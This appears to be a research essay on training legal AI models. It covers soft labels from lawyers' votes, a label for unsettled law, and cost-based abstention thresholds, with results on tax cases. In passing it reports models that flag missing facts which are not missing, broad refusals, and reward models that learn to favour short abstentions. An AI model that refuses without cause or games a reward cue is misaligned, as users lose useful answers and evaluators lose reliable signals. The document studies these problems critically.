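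The benefit can also be hard to separate from other changes in training. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators search 1,482 tweets for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. The task resembles legal interpretation because readers must work out what an author left unsaid. On 149 test tweets, a model trained on majority labels found 31 of the 51 implicit arguments (60.8%), and one trained on soft labels found 36 (70.6%), an improvement of five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, soft labels lowered the share found from 67.1% to 64.8% but slightly improved the model's overall scores.

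Pastor and Oostdijk's soft labels were probabilities from the Dawid–Skene method, not vote shares. The two models also had different training objectives, as the first used cross-entropy with extra weight for the rarer answer and the second used focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. Either change could have affected how many implicit arguments the model found, and Pastor and Oostdijk call their results preliminary.

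Evidence on larger language models is mixed. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compared a small model trained on vote shares with several copies of LLaMA 2, a larger language model. Each copy learned from one annotator's labels at a time, and the researchers combined the copies' answers into a distribution. On hate speech, with 7,000 training examples, the small model came closer to the annotators, with a cross-entropy of 0.76 versus 1.24 for the LLaMA 2 copies. On abusive conversations, with 2,501 examples, the LLaMA 2 copies did better, scoring 0.62 versus 0.98 for the small model.

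The size of the datasets may explain the reversal, but so may the way they recorded annotators. The conversation data identified each annotator, so a copy could learn one person's habits. The hate-speech data didn't, so each copy learned from a mixture of people. This suggests that developers should record each lawyer's votes under a consistent code, even if they initially plan to train only on the vote shares.

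Human votes also still seem worth collecting. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared small models trained on repeated human labels with the best results from large language models that had no such training. The small models predicted disagreement better on eight of ten test sets, including all those on emotions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of language models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and differed from model to model. None of these experiments used statutes, so they can't show how well a large model would learn lawyers' vote shares.

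### The confidence levels in tax opinions

American tax lawyers already use a graded scale. A client planning a doubtful transaction can ask for a written opinion on its tax treatment, and the conclusion normally states one of several confidence levels. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five, from strongest to weakest: "will", "should", "more likely than not", "substantial authority" and "reasonable basis".

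The lower levels have legal consequences. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that tax preparers can face a penalty for taking an unreasonable position that understates the tax. They generally need substantial authority for a position, but a reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses the position. For tax shelters, the position must be more likely than not to be right.

| Level | What the Treasury regulations provide | Percentages that practitioners use |
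|---|---|---|
| Will | Above the highest level that the preparer penalty requires | "Nearly assured" |
| Should | Above the highest level that the preparer penalty requires | About 60% |
| More likely than not | A greater than 50% likelihood of success on the merits | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities have substantial weight compared with opposing ones | About 40% |
| Reasonable basis | Significantly higher than "not frivolous"; a merely arguable position isn't enough | 10–20%, 20–25% or about 33% |

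Only "more likely than not" has an official percentage. Substantial authority has none, according to The Tax Adviser, although the regulations rank it between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not". "Should" doesn't come directly from the tax code or the regulations, according to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*.

The other percentages are professional conventions, and lawyers don't agree on them. Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* puts a reasonable basis at roughly one chance in three, while the same firm's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts it at 20% or 25%. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at about 10–20%.

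Suppose a developer converts "reasonable basis" to 0.15, but the lawyers who chose it meant one chance in three. The model learns a consistent error of about 18 percentage points. This adds only about 0.03 to its expected Brier score, so the developer could easily miss it. It is safer to train the model to choose among the levels, with the share of lawyers who chose each one as the target. Cross-entropy works the same way for five options as for two.

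Two features of the tax scale would be useful for other statutes. First, the regulations forbid preparers to count the chance that nobody will audit the return, so the level reflects only the strength of the legal position. Lawyers labeling the scooter case similarly need to be told to ignore the chance that no warden will enforce the ban. Second, the regulations accept that there can be substantial authority for more than one position. A lawyer could therefore find substantial authority both for banning the scooter and for allowing it. A single probability of 0.5 doesn't express this, because a lawyer who found hardly any authority on either side could also give 0.5.

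### False precision

Counter Tax's *What a Tax Opinion Answers, and What It Doesn't*, a Canadian adviser's guide, defends advisers who refuse to put percentages on "will" and "should" opinions. It argues that a tax judgment isn't repeated over a thousand trials and that numbers imply too much precision.

The first argument applies more to credences than to vote shares. Nobody can rerun a court case a thousand times, but a developer could in principle ask a thousand lawyers about the scooter, so the share who would say "yes" is an ordinary frequency. The second argument applies to both, since ten votes give only a rough estimate of the profession's view. A model output of "70.0%" based on those votes overstates what anyone knows, while "most lawyers, but perhaps not a large majority" would be a fair summary.

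The number also depends on how the developer computes it. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways to combine annotators' verdicts, confidence ratings and second choices into labels. For the earlier panel of seven lawyers at 55% for "yes" and three at 95% for "no", the vote share was 0.70 and the average credence 0.40. Weighting each vote by the lawyer's confidence gives 3.85/(3.85 + 2.85), or about 0.57. Each is a reasonable summary of the same ten answers, but a model will lean toward "yes" if trained on the vote share and toward "no" if trained on the average credence. The developer should choose the method before seeing the results and state what the number means.

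### Small panels and mistaken votes

With small panels, individual targets are often far from the true share of the profession that would say "yes". If that share is 70%, a panel of ten will give a target of 0.5 or less about 15% of the time and 0.9 or more about 15% of the time. But these errors largely cancel out over many similar cases. A model that can't tell a thousand scooter-like cases apart will learn a probability close to 0.7, even if only one lawyer voted on each.

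Soft targets don't require a large panel for every case, because errors in individual targets cancel out across similar cases. With a fixed number of votes, a developer can cover more cases with fewer lawyers on each without making the model overconfident, whereas majority labels would make it overconfident even if they came from larger panels. The errors don't cancel if the model is large enough to memorise each target, or if a case is so unusual that no others resemble it. The developer still needs some larger panels for testing, because one vote isn't enough to check the model's answer on a single case.

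A developer might correct for small panels by replacing the raw vote share with the earlier estimate of the profession's share, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *k* "yes" votes out of *n*. A unanimous "yes" vote of ten then gives a target of 0.92 instead of 1, and a unanimous "yes" vote of three gives 0.80. If most cases in the dataset are as clear as the car, the model learns to hedge too much on all of them. Training on the raw shares avoids this, since the model can average over similar cases by itself.

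Mistaken votes have a similar effect and don't cancel out. If one lawyer in twenty ticks the wrong box on clear cases, the average target for the car is 0.95, and the model learns to give a 5% chance that the ban doesn't cover it. A majority vote would have removed nearly all of these slips. Singh and colleagues argue that the annotators' votes are the correct target when disagreement is legitimate, but a developer has to establish first that it is. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, also call for separating plausible differences of opinion from annotation errors. Sorting out the causes of disagreement before training therefore matters more for soft targets than for majority labels.

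### Who was on the panel

A vote share can also depend on which lawyers are asked. Suppose 90% of textualists and 40% of purposivists would say that the by-law covers the scooter. The expected vote share is 0.70 if the panel is drawn from a group that is 60% textualist and 40% purposivist, 0.85 if the group is 90% textualist, and 0.55 if it is 30% textualist. Asking more lawyers from the same group wouldn't correct for the group's makeup.

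Such effects can be large. In Pastor and Oostdijk's data, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha) across batches of tweets, although the task and guidelines stayed the same. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the variation mainly to which annotators worked on each batch. Three annotators tended to see the same arguments, and agreement fell when others replaced them. A model trained on the vote shares would learn to treat the replacements' tweets as more ambiguous, even though agreement fell mainly because different people had labeled them.

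Judges' votes have the same problem. The European Court of Human Rights includes a judge from the country being sued, and Xu and colleagues cite research showing that these national judges dissent more often when the court finds a violation. A six-to-one vote may then depend more on who sat on the case than on the law. The judges also divided somewhat more in cases against countries with strong democratic reputations. This could reflect harder legal questions or greater deference to those governments, and the vote counts don't show which.

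A developer can reduce the problem by deciding in advance whose opinion the target should represent, such as all lawyers who practise local government law in one country. Panels should mix backgrounds in every batch of cases. If some groups are overrepresented, the developer can calculate the vote share within each group and weight it by the group's share of the profession. Weighting wouldn't work for the panel of nine textualists and one purposivist in the scooter example, because a single vote can't give a reliable share for purposivists.

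Adding votes from language models doesn't make a panel more representative. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of experiments that compared two versions of a product. A model's votes on the same question were so strongly correlated that sixteen of them carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Models that differed in design or instructions also agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real results. If a developer combined sixteen such votes with those of ten lawyers and weighted every vote equally, the sixteen would make up more than 60% of the soft target but add only about as much information as two independent voters.

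## A separate label for unsettled law

A soft target of 0.5 means that lawyers are evenly divided over whether a ride-on toy car is a vehicle, not that the law leaves the question open. Labeling the case "unsettled" means that the by-law and other legal sources don't settle the question. If a binding court had decided it last month, that label would be false, however unsure the model was.

### What each kind of abstention claims

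A model can decline to give a verdict for reasons unrelated to the state of the law.

| Abstention | What the claim is about | A case where it is false | What would allow a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | The model | The model reliably gets such cases right when it has to answer | More training, or a lawyer |
| "A fact is missing" | The description of the case | The missing fact is the scooter's color | The fact |
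| "The facts conflict" | The description of the case | One sentence says "electric" and another "battery-powered" | A correction from whoever supplied the facts |
| "A source is missing" | The documents supplied | The documents include the by-law's definition of "vehicle" | The document |
| "The law is unsettled" | The law on a given date | The case is an ordinary car driven through the gate | A ruling or an amendment |

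The last column offers a practical test, which is to ask what would remove the doubt. If the client could resolve it over the phone, a fact is missing. If any competent local lawyer could answer at once and others would agree, the model lacks the relevant legal knowledge. The law is unsettled only if lawyers would still disagree with the client's answer and every source in front of them.

If a developer labels all five "abstain", the model can't learn which remedy to suggest. The woman with the scooter might wait for a court ruling when she only needed to say whether she was riding it.

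A case can involve both a missing fact and an unsettled legal question. Suppose nobody knows whether the toy car's battery was working, and lawyers agree that a toy with a dead battery is allowed. The model should ask about the battery first, because the answer may make the legal question irrelevant.

A developer can define a case as "unsettled" when at least two readings have support in the sources and no source decides between them. Lawyers can check both conditions without resolving the dispute over whether contested cases have right answers.

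### Why a probability of 0.5 is not enough

Suppose two models both give a 50% chance that the ban covers the toy car. The first has learned that lawyers split evenly on toy cars. The second has learned nothing about them, so it can't distinguish whether they belong with ordinary cars, which every lawyer would ban, or with prams, which every lawyer would allow. If half the cases it can't tell apart are like ordinary cars and half are like prams, 0.5 is the best probability it can give.

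Both models are calibrated, and both get a Brier score of 0.25 on every vote because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Their answers and scores are the same, but their users should act differently. A user of the second model could ask one lawyer and, if the case turned out to be settled, rely on the reply, whereas a user of the first would get a reply that the next lawyer might well contradict.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same problem with coins. A calibrated model may give heads a 50% probability because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. They also found a way to tell these situations apart without a separate label, which somewhat weakens the argument for adding one.

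Their method trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and lets it see the first answer while it predicts the second. A model that already knows how the experts divide gains nothing from seeing one expert's answer. A model that doesn't know can improve its prediction. For the answer "yes", the measure of what the model doesn't know is

*V* = *P*(yes) × [*P*(yes, given that another expert said yes) − *P*(yes)].

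If the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, *V* is the variance of the true vote share around the model's estimate, and the square root of *V* is the typical size of the error.

| State of the model | *P*(yes) | *P*(yes) after seeing a "yes" | *V* | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that lawyers split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Can't tell cases with 90% "yes" from cases with 10% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
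| Can't tell unanimous "yes" from unanimous "no" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, two lawyers both say "yes" with probability (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.41, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.82.

The method needs at least two votes on every case. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that, without assumptions about how the data arose, a model trained on one answer per case can estimate only its total uncertainty. A dataset with one lawyer per case can be good enough for soft targets, but it provides no pairs of votes, whereas a panel of ten provides 45 pairs per case.

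The two lawyers must also be drawn independently from the profession. Suppose they come from the same firm and their votes have a correlation of 0.2. A "yes" from one then raises the chance of a "yes" from the other from 0.5 to 0.6. A model that predicted the profession's split exactly would appear to have a typical error of 0.22.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous images, artificial language and a navigation task, so nobody yet knows how well it works for statutes. Even if it works perfectly, a *V* of zero shows only that the model has learned how lawyers vote. *V* would also be zero if half the lawyers had never read the relevant transport act and the model had learned to expect that. The method can therefore help check a model's "I do not know", but it can't establish that the law is unsettled or identify what the dispute is about.

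### A standard that a lawyer can check

To count as valid, an answer of "unsettled" should name the disputed words, state the competing readings with authority for each, and say what would settle the point. An acceptable answer about the toy car might run as follows:

*The dispute is about the word "vehicle". Dictionaries support a reading that covers anything self-propelled that carries a person. The neighboring clause on parking fees supports a narrower reading, limited to motor traffic. No court has chosen between them. A binding ruling on the word, or an amendment defining it, would settle the question.*

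Requiring the model to identify the disputed words rules out general remarks about how complicated the law is. Requiring it to cite authority for each reading makes it hard to call the ordinary car unsettled, because nobody has a good source for letting it in. The last requirement catches abstentions that rest on a missing fact rather than unsettled law, such as when the model writes that the answer depends on whether the woman was riding.

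*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a similar label. Annotators would link each important claim in a model's answer to a legal source and record how well the source supports it. They would use "unsettled" if valid sources conflict or no controlling source resolves the claim. Separate labels cover a source that discusses the topic but doesn't address the claim ("no address") and one that doesn't apply because of its place, date or legal status ("out of scope").

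An annotator could misapply the second half of their definition by counting only court rulings as controlling sources. No court has interpreted the park by-law, so the annotator would call every case under it unsettled, including the car. The requirement of competing readings prevents this. The by-law is itself a controlling source, and its words are clear enough to cover an ordinary car.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for requiring an "unsettled" label to list the rival readings. It discusses the American judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". An unqualified answer to such a question can present a choice about what the word should cover as an empirical fact. It also omits the readings that the parties are arguing about, as would an "unsettled" label on its own.

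A program can check that the quoted words appear in the by-law and that the citations are genuine, but a lawyer has to judge whether a source supports the reading attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that an annotator needs 10 to 20 minutes per question to draft the claims and link the sources, and that legal review may add 20 to 40 minutes for difficult items. They budget 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions, but warn that hard items may take longer, and unsettled cases are likely to be hard.

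A label can meet the standard and still be false. A model could cite a real dictionary for the view that "vehicle" means commercial traffic, and conclude that the law on ordinary cars is unsettled. Heydari and Leowald want legal AI to identify "points of genuine legal contestation", but the panel still has to decide whether a dispute is genuine, because a list of citations can't establish that. If ten lawyers see both readings and all reject the same one, the label is false.

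### What existing abstention data test

Most of the available data on legal abstention come from questions with known answers, where researchers removed or corrupted something a model needs. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what it decided) blanked out. The model had to pick the missing holding from a list or answer that none of the options fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

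Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious system, Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was on the list, so about 45% of its "none" answers were wrong. None of these items tests for unsettled law, because the court described the earlier case's holding in every one, and "none" was correct only when the list omitted that holding.

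#### LegalRewardBench

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents LegalRewardBench, a dataset for training reward models, which score other models' answers. The researchers started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. In the answerable version of a question, a model received that passage and nine others. For the unanswerable version, they removed the supporting passage and everything in the same group of sections, then supplied ten other passages.

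The researchers chose the other passages in three ways, which gave six versions of each question. Four models responded to every version, and a language model labeled the resulting 2,400 responses. The researchers then compared the responses in pairs. When the supporting passage was missing, they ranked an abstention above an attempted answer. When it was present, they ranked an attempt above an abstention, and compared two attempts first by whether the passages supported them, then by correctness and completeness. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs.

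| Reason for the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Passage present: an answer beats an abstention | 610 |
| Passage missing: an abstention beats an answer | 347 |
| One answer has better support in the passages | 169 |
| One answer is correct and the other is not | 56 |
| One answer is more complete | 38 |

Abstention is the preferred response in only 28% of the pairs, and in each of those the law has an answer but the model wasn't given the passage that contains it. One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The preferred response changes from an answer to an abstention when the relevant passage is withheld, even though the law is the same. The preference therefore depends on the documents supplied, and the labeling scheme has no separate category for explaining that the law is unsettled.

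A model can also do well on these questions by using cues that wouldn't help it identify a contested case. In the unanswerable versions, the four models abstained 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% when a search method had picked passages that resembled the question. They were better at detecting irrelevant passages than at detecting that relevant-looking ones lacked the answer. In the toy car case, the passages are the right ones, so neither skill would reveal that the case is contested.

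Length is another misleading cue. The preferred abstentions averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), while the rejected answers averaged 104. Training on versions rewritten to balance the lengths, together with general non-legal pairs, raised one reward model's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.9% (chance is 50%). A valid explanation of why the law is unsettled takes several sentences, so a reward model that recognized abstentions by their brevity could misjudge it.

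Other language models mostly agreed with the labels, and using their labels instead would have reversed only 1.2% of the preferences. But Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't replace checking by legal experts.

#### Missing and contradictory facts in tax cases

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) changed the facts instead of the documents. They used 91 short cases about American federal income tax, each with a correct amount calculated from the statute. In one, Alice earned $39,212, and she and her husband Bob filed separate returns. The version with a missing fact replaces her earnings with the statement that she "had income". The contradictory version includes statements that the couple filed jointly and that they filed separately.

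After manual review, there were 78 cases with a missing number and 108 with a contradiction. Six models received the statute and the facts, and had to return an amount, or "null" if the facts didn't determine one. In a separate test, the same models only had to indicate whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The table gives averages over three runs for the four models that were accurate on the original cases.

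| | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.7-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases: within 10% of the correct tax | 96.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Missing fact: abstained | 64.5% | 27.4% | 92.3% | 67.5% |
| Contradiction: abstained | 1.2% | 14.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction: gave the original answer | 74.7% | 63.3% | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Contradiction: flagged it when checking | 77.2% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 83.0% |

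The four models didn't always abstain when facts were missing. They gave the original answer in at most 1.3% of these cases, which is unsurprising because the number they needed was gone. When they didn't abstain, they usually returned an unsupported amount, and Qwen3.7-Plus returned $0 in up to 47% of the cases.

When asked to check the facts, each of the six models reported a missing fact in 95% to 100% of the cases that lacked one. But together they also reported one in 80% of the original cases. If half of a firm's files lacked a necessary fact, a flag with these error rates would be right only about 55% of the time. Some of the flags on the original cases may be defensible, because the descriptions leave out details such as age that a strict reader might want. The contradiction flag was much more precise and appeared on only 2.5% of the original cases.

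Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two tasks, so that the system abstained whenever the check found a contradiction. Abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 77% and 83% for the four accurate models, while their accuracy on the original cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Asking a separate question can evidently reveal a problem that a model overlooks while calculating.

That success doesn't show that a model can recognize contested law, because the statute gives a definite answer once somebody corrects the facts, as Alice can by saying how she filed. But in the toy car case, the facts are already complete and consistent, so a perfect fact checker would approve it and let the model give a verdict.

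The models also did worse when a contradiction depended on a legal rule. They flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts between joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. A child is a dependent only if the family meets certain legal tests, so some of these facts may not conflict, and Sadowski and Chudziak think the models were partly right not to flag them. The high scores come from statements that directly contradict each other, and two defensible readings of one word don't create that kind of contradiction in the facts.

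#### Data on contested law

Researchers have collected contested cases for other purposes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how easily arguments sway a model on hard legal questions, which it defines as those on which competent experts are likely to disagree. It uses dissents in appeal courts to find such questions, and its Irish sample is the five most recent split decisions of Ireland's Supreme Court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used their 500 split American decisions to test whether models answer consistently.

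A developer could turn such cases into abstention data by dating each question to the day before the ruling. The majority and the dissent would supply the competing readings and the authority for each. Lawyers would have to remove cases where the judges disagreed about facts or procedure, and cases that an earlier binding decision had settled. The dataset would also need settled cases, or a model could get a perfect score by calling everything unsettled.

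### Objections to the label

If a developer labels both a 55-to-45 split and a 75-to-25 split among lawyers "unsettled", a model trained only on that label can't learn the difference, which may matter to a user. Suppose a woman risks a £50 fine for riding a scooter through a park, a warden stops every rider, and going around would take time she values at £15. Suppose also that the chance of a conviction equals the share of lawyers who think the ban applies. If 45% think it applies, the expected fine is £22.50, so she should go around. If only 25% do, the expected fine is £12.50, and riding through is cheaper.

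Any abstention threshold puts unequal vote splits under the same label, which is a good reason not to use the label alone. The developer already has the votes and can store the vote share beside the label.

Another objection is that the label gives no guidance to a user who must act. Taranukhin and Shwartz partly answer it by separating the state of the law from what the model should do about it. In their scheme, a response can answer, narrow the claim, ask for facts, warn, correct a false premise, abstain, or combine several of these. They tried it on six questions with three hand-written answers each. A broad refusal was inadequate for every question, because the model could have said something useful about each. The pilot can't show how real models behave, and most of its questions concern exceptions, outdated law or missing facts rather than unsettled law.

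The model can tell the woman with the scooter that the law is unsettled and suggest something lawful on either reading, such as going around. A benefits official has no such option if one reading requires her to grant a claim and the other requires her to refuse it. She needs a verdict, and the model can argue for the better-supported one, provided it also cites the contrary authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz would accept such an argument even if it later lost in court. The objection remains strong against training that accepts only a one-word answer, because "unsettled" then replaces the verdict.

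An "unsettled" label can also become false when a court rules on the question. Verdicts and soft targets go out of date too, but unsettled labels probably do so faster, because people tend to litigate questions whose answers are in doubt. If courts settled 10% of a dataset's remaining unsettled questions each year, about 27% of the original unsettled labels would be wrong after three years.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that when the law changes, developers keep the old item as a test of the law on its original date and add a new item for the law after the change. Developers can also search the statements of what would settle each point to find the labels that a new ruling may affect.

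Lawyers would still have to review those cases one at a time, because a single ruling can affect them differently. In the earlier example, a ruling against mopeds would also settle the case of the motorized scooter. According to Heydari and Leowald, the same ruling would exclude a child's tricycle from the ban, because a tricycle can't reach dangerous speeds. But an ambulance raises a consideration that the court never weighed, so the next court could decide either way, and "unsettled" could still be the right label.

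## How much disagreement should trigger abstention

A developer who uses an "unsettled" label has to set two thresholds, though people often call both "the abstention threshold". The label threshold is how divided the lawyers must be about the law before a case receives the label, and the answer threshold is how low the trained model's confidence must be before it withholds a verdict.

A model that has never encountered an act exempting mobility scooters may assign low confidence to its answer in a case that every lawyer considers settled. The same model can assign 95% probability to lawyers splitting evenly on the toy car, and so high confidence to the label "unsettled".

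### Deriving the answer threshold from costs

The usual way to set the answer threshold is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right verdict, −*c* for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining. If its verdict has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

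Answering is better than abstaining if this is more than *a*, which means that

*p* > (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer threshold | Scooter, at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | Answer |
| +1 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 | Answer |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| +1 | 0 | +0.75 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 0.90 | Abstain |

With a penalty of 3, a verdict on the scooter has an expected reward of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model does better by abstaining, which earns 0. A developer can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving a reward of 0.75 for abstaining.

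The second row is a common scheme, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes to the TruthRL training method. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statute covers a case, one of the two verdicts always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a calibrated model never gains by abstaining. Even for the toy car, where the probability is exactly 0.5, a guess and an abstention both have an expected reward of 0. The scheme makes more sense for open questions. If a model has no idea when somebody's birthday is, its best guess has about one chance in 365 of being right and an expected reward of about −0.99, so abstaining is better.

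*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the threshold and works out the penalty. If abstaining earns 0, a penalty of *c* gives a threshold of *t* = *c*/(1 + *c*), so the penalty for a given threshold is *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but the 2 must be a slip, since the formula gives 3. The difference matters for the scooter, because a penalty of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.67 and makes "yes" the better answer.

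Kalai and colleagues also want every test question to state its threshold and penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which amounts to a threshold of zero. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm, because it depends on the problem, the application and the user. If the question states the threshold, one model can in principle do best at every threshold. A law firm could then ask for verdicts only above 90% confidence, while a student practising arguments could ask for a best guess.

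A model might not adjust its answers as the instructions require, though. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 100/101, or about 99%. The prompts gave only the points and an instruction to maximise the expected reward, so each model had to work out the threshold itself.

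The probability *p* in Chow's rule is the chance that the grader will mark the verdict as right, which depends on how the label is produced. For the scooter, *p* is 0.7 if the grader uses the vote of one randomly chosen lawyer and 0.90 if it uses the majority vote of a new panel of nine. With the panel, abstaining is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 9. A developer who switches from single votes to majority labels without raising the penalty therefore allows verdicts on cases where lawyers are more divided.

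### Imperfect confidence and unequal errors

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

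Models' confidence doesn't reliably show whether their answers are right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence between 73% and 86% of the time. With that much overlap, any useful threshold will let some errors through and block some correct answers. Contested cases could make the overlap worse, since the "right" answer may depend on who voted.

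Another approach is to limit how often the model abstains. *Abstaining Classification* describes methods that minimise the loss from errors while keeping the abstention rate below a chosen level. A firm whose lawyers have time to check one answer in ten could withhold the least confident tenth. The firm doesn't have to decide how bad an abstention is compared with an error, but the confidence threshold depends on which questions arrive. In a week with many cases like the toy car, the firm would send out verdicts that it would have withheld in a week with fewer.

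A single threshold is also wrong when the two errors have different costs. With the earlier figures, a wrong "no" costs the woman on the scooter a £50 fine, while a wrong "yes" costs her a £15 detour. The model can also abstain and tell her to call the parks office, which takes £5 worth of her time and reliably tells her whether she would be fined. Let *p* now be the probability that the ban applies.

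"Yes, it applies" has an expected cost of £15 × (1 − *p*), which is less than £5 if *p* is above 0.67. "No" has an expected cost of £50 × *p*, which is less than £5 only if *p* is below 0.10. The model should abstain if *p* is between those values. If it is 70% sure that the ban applies, it should tell her so, but if it is 70% sure that the ban doesn't apply, it should send her to the parks office.

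*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for such pairs of thresholds. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate abstention cost for each case. For example, if the parks office is closed on Sundays, that cost should be higher on a Sunday, and the model should require less confidence to give a verdict.

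### What errors and refusals cost in tax filing

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used actual tax penalties to put a price on errors. They had models calculate the tax owed in 100 invented cases under nine sections of the United States tax code. If *y* is the correct tax and *ŷ* is the model's figure, the cost of one case is

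- *ŷ* − *y* if the model overstates the tax;
- 0.2(*y* − *ŷ*) if it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of *y*, whichever is larger;
- $270 if it refuses to answer;
- $0 otherwise.

The 20% is the legal penalty for a substantial understatement, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes, according to the Internal Revenue Service. A company that paid for the model's mistakes and refusals would have to charge at least the average cost per case to break even.

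In the table, "direct" means the model calculated the tax itself. "Program" means it translated the statute and the facts into a logic program, which a computer then ran. The system refused to answer if the program failed or, in the rows with two attempts, if the two results differed. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
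| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| Always answer $0 | 5 | 95 | 0 | $16,227.11 ± 7,805.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 ± 225.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two direct attempts agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94.20 ± 59.76 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 ± 492.99 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 ± 2,637.94 |
| o3, program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 ± 22.16 |
| o3, two programs agree | 65 | 9 | 26 | $77.51 ± 22.41 |

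DeepSeek-R1 was right in 74 cases when it answered directly, but its errors cost about $1,170 each, which made it slightly more expensive than a system that always refuses. At that error cost, the model should answer under Chow's rule only if its confidence is above 1 − 270/1,170, or 77%. Requiring two attempts to agree removed many of the most expensive mistakes, and the remaining errors cost only about $290 each. Refusals then accounted for $59.40 of the $94.20 cost.

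The same check made o3's programs more expensive. Their errors cost only about $136 each, half as much as a refusal. The second attempt added 16 refusals, which raised the average cost by $43.20, but saved only $13.12 in errors. A threshold that makes sense for one system can therefore be wasteful for another on the same task.

Accuracy alone was a poor guide to these costs, because they depend on the size of the errors. When answering directly, o3 got eight more cases right than GPT-4.1 but cost twelve times as much.

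The error bars are wide and overlap. DeepSeek-R1's average cost could plausibly be anywhere from $79 to $530 with direct answers and from $34 to $154 with two attempts. Both methods were tested on the same 100 cases, so comparing them case by case would test the difference better.

The formula also assigns a $4,000 cost to overstating the tax by $4,000, but no cost to understating it by the same amount. A model trained to minimise this cost would learn to give lower figures when in doubt. A developer who wants an accurate reading of the statute would need to change the formula, though it may describe a taxpayer's finances fairly well.

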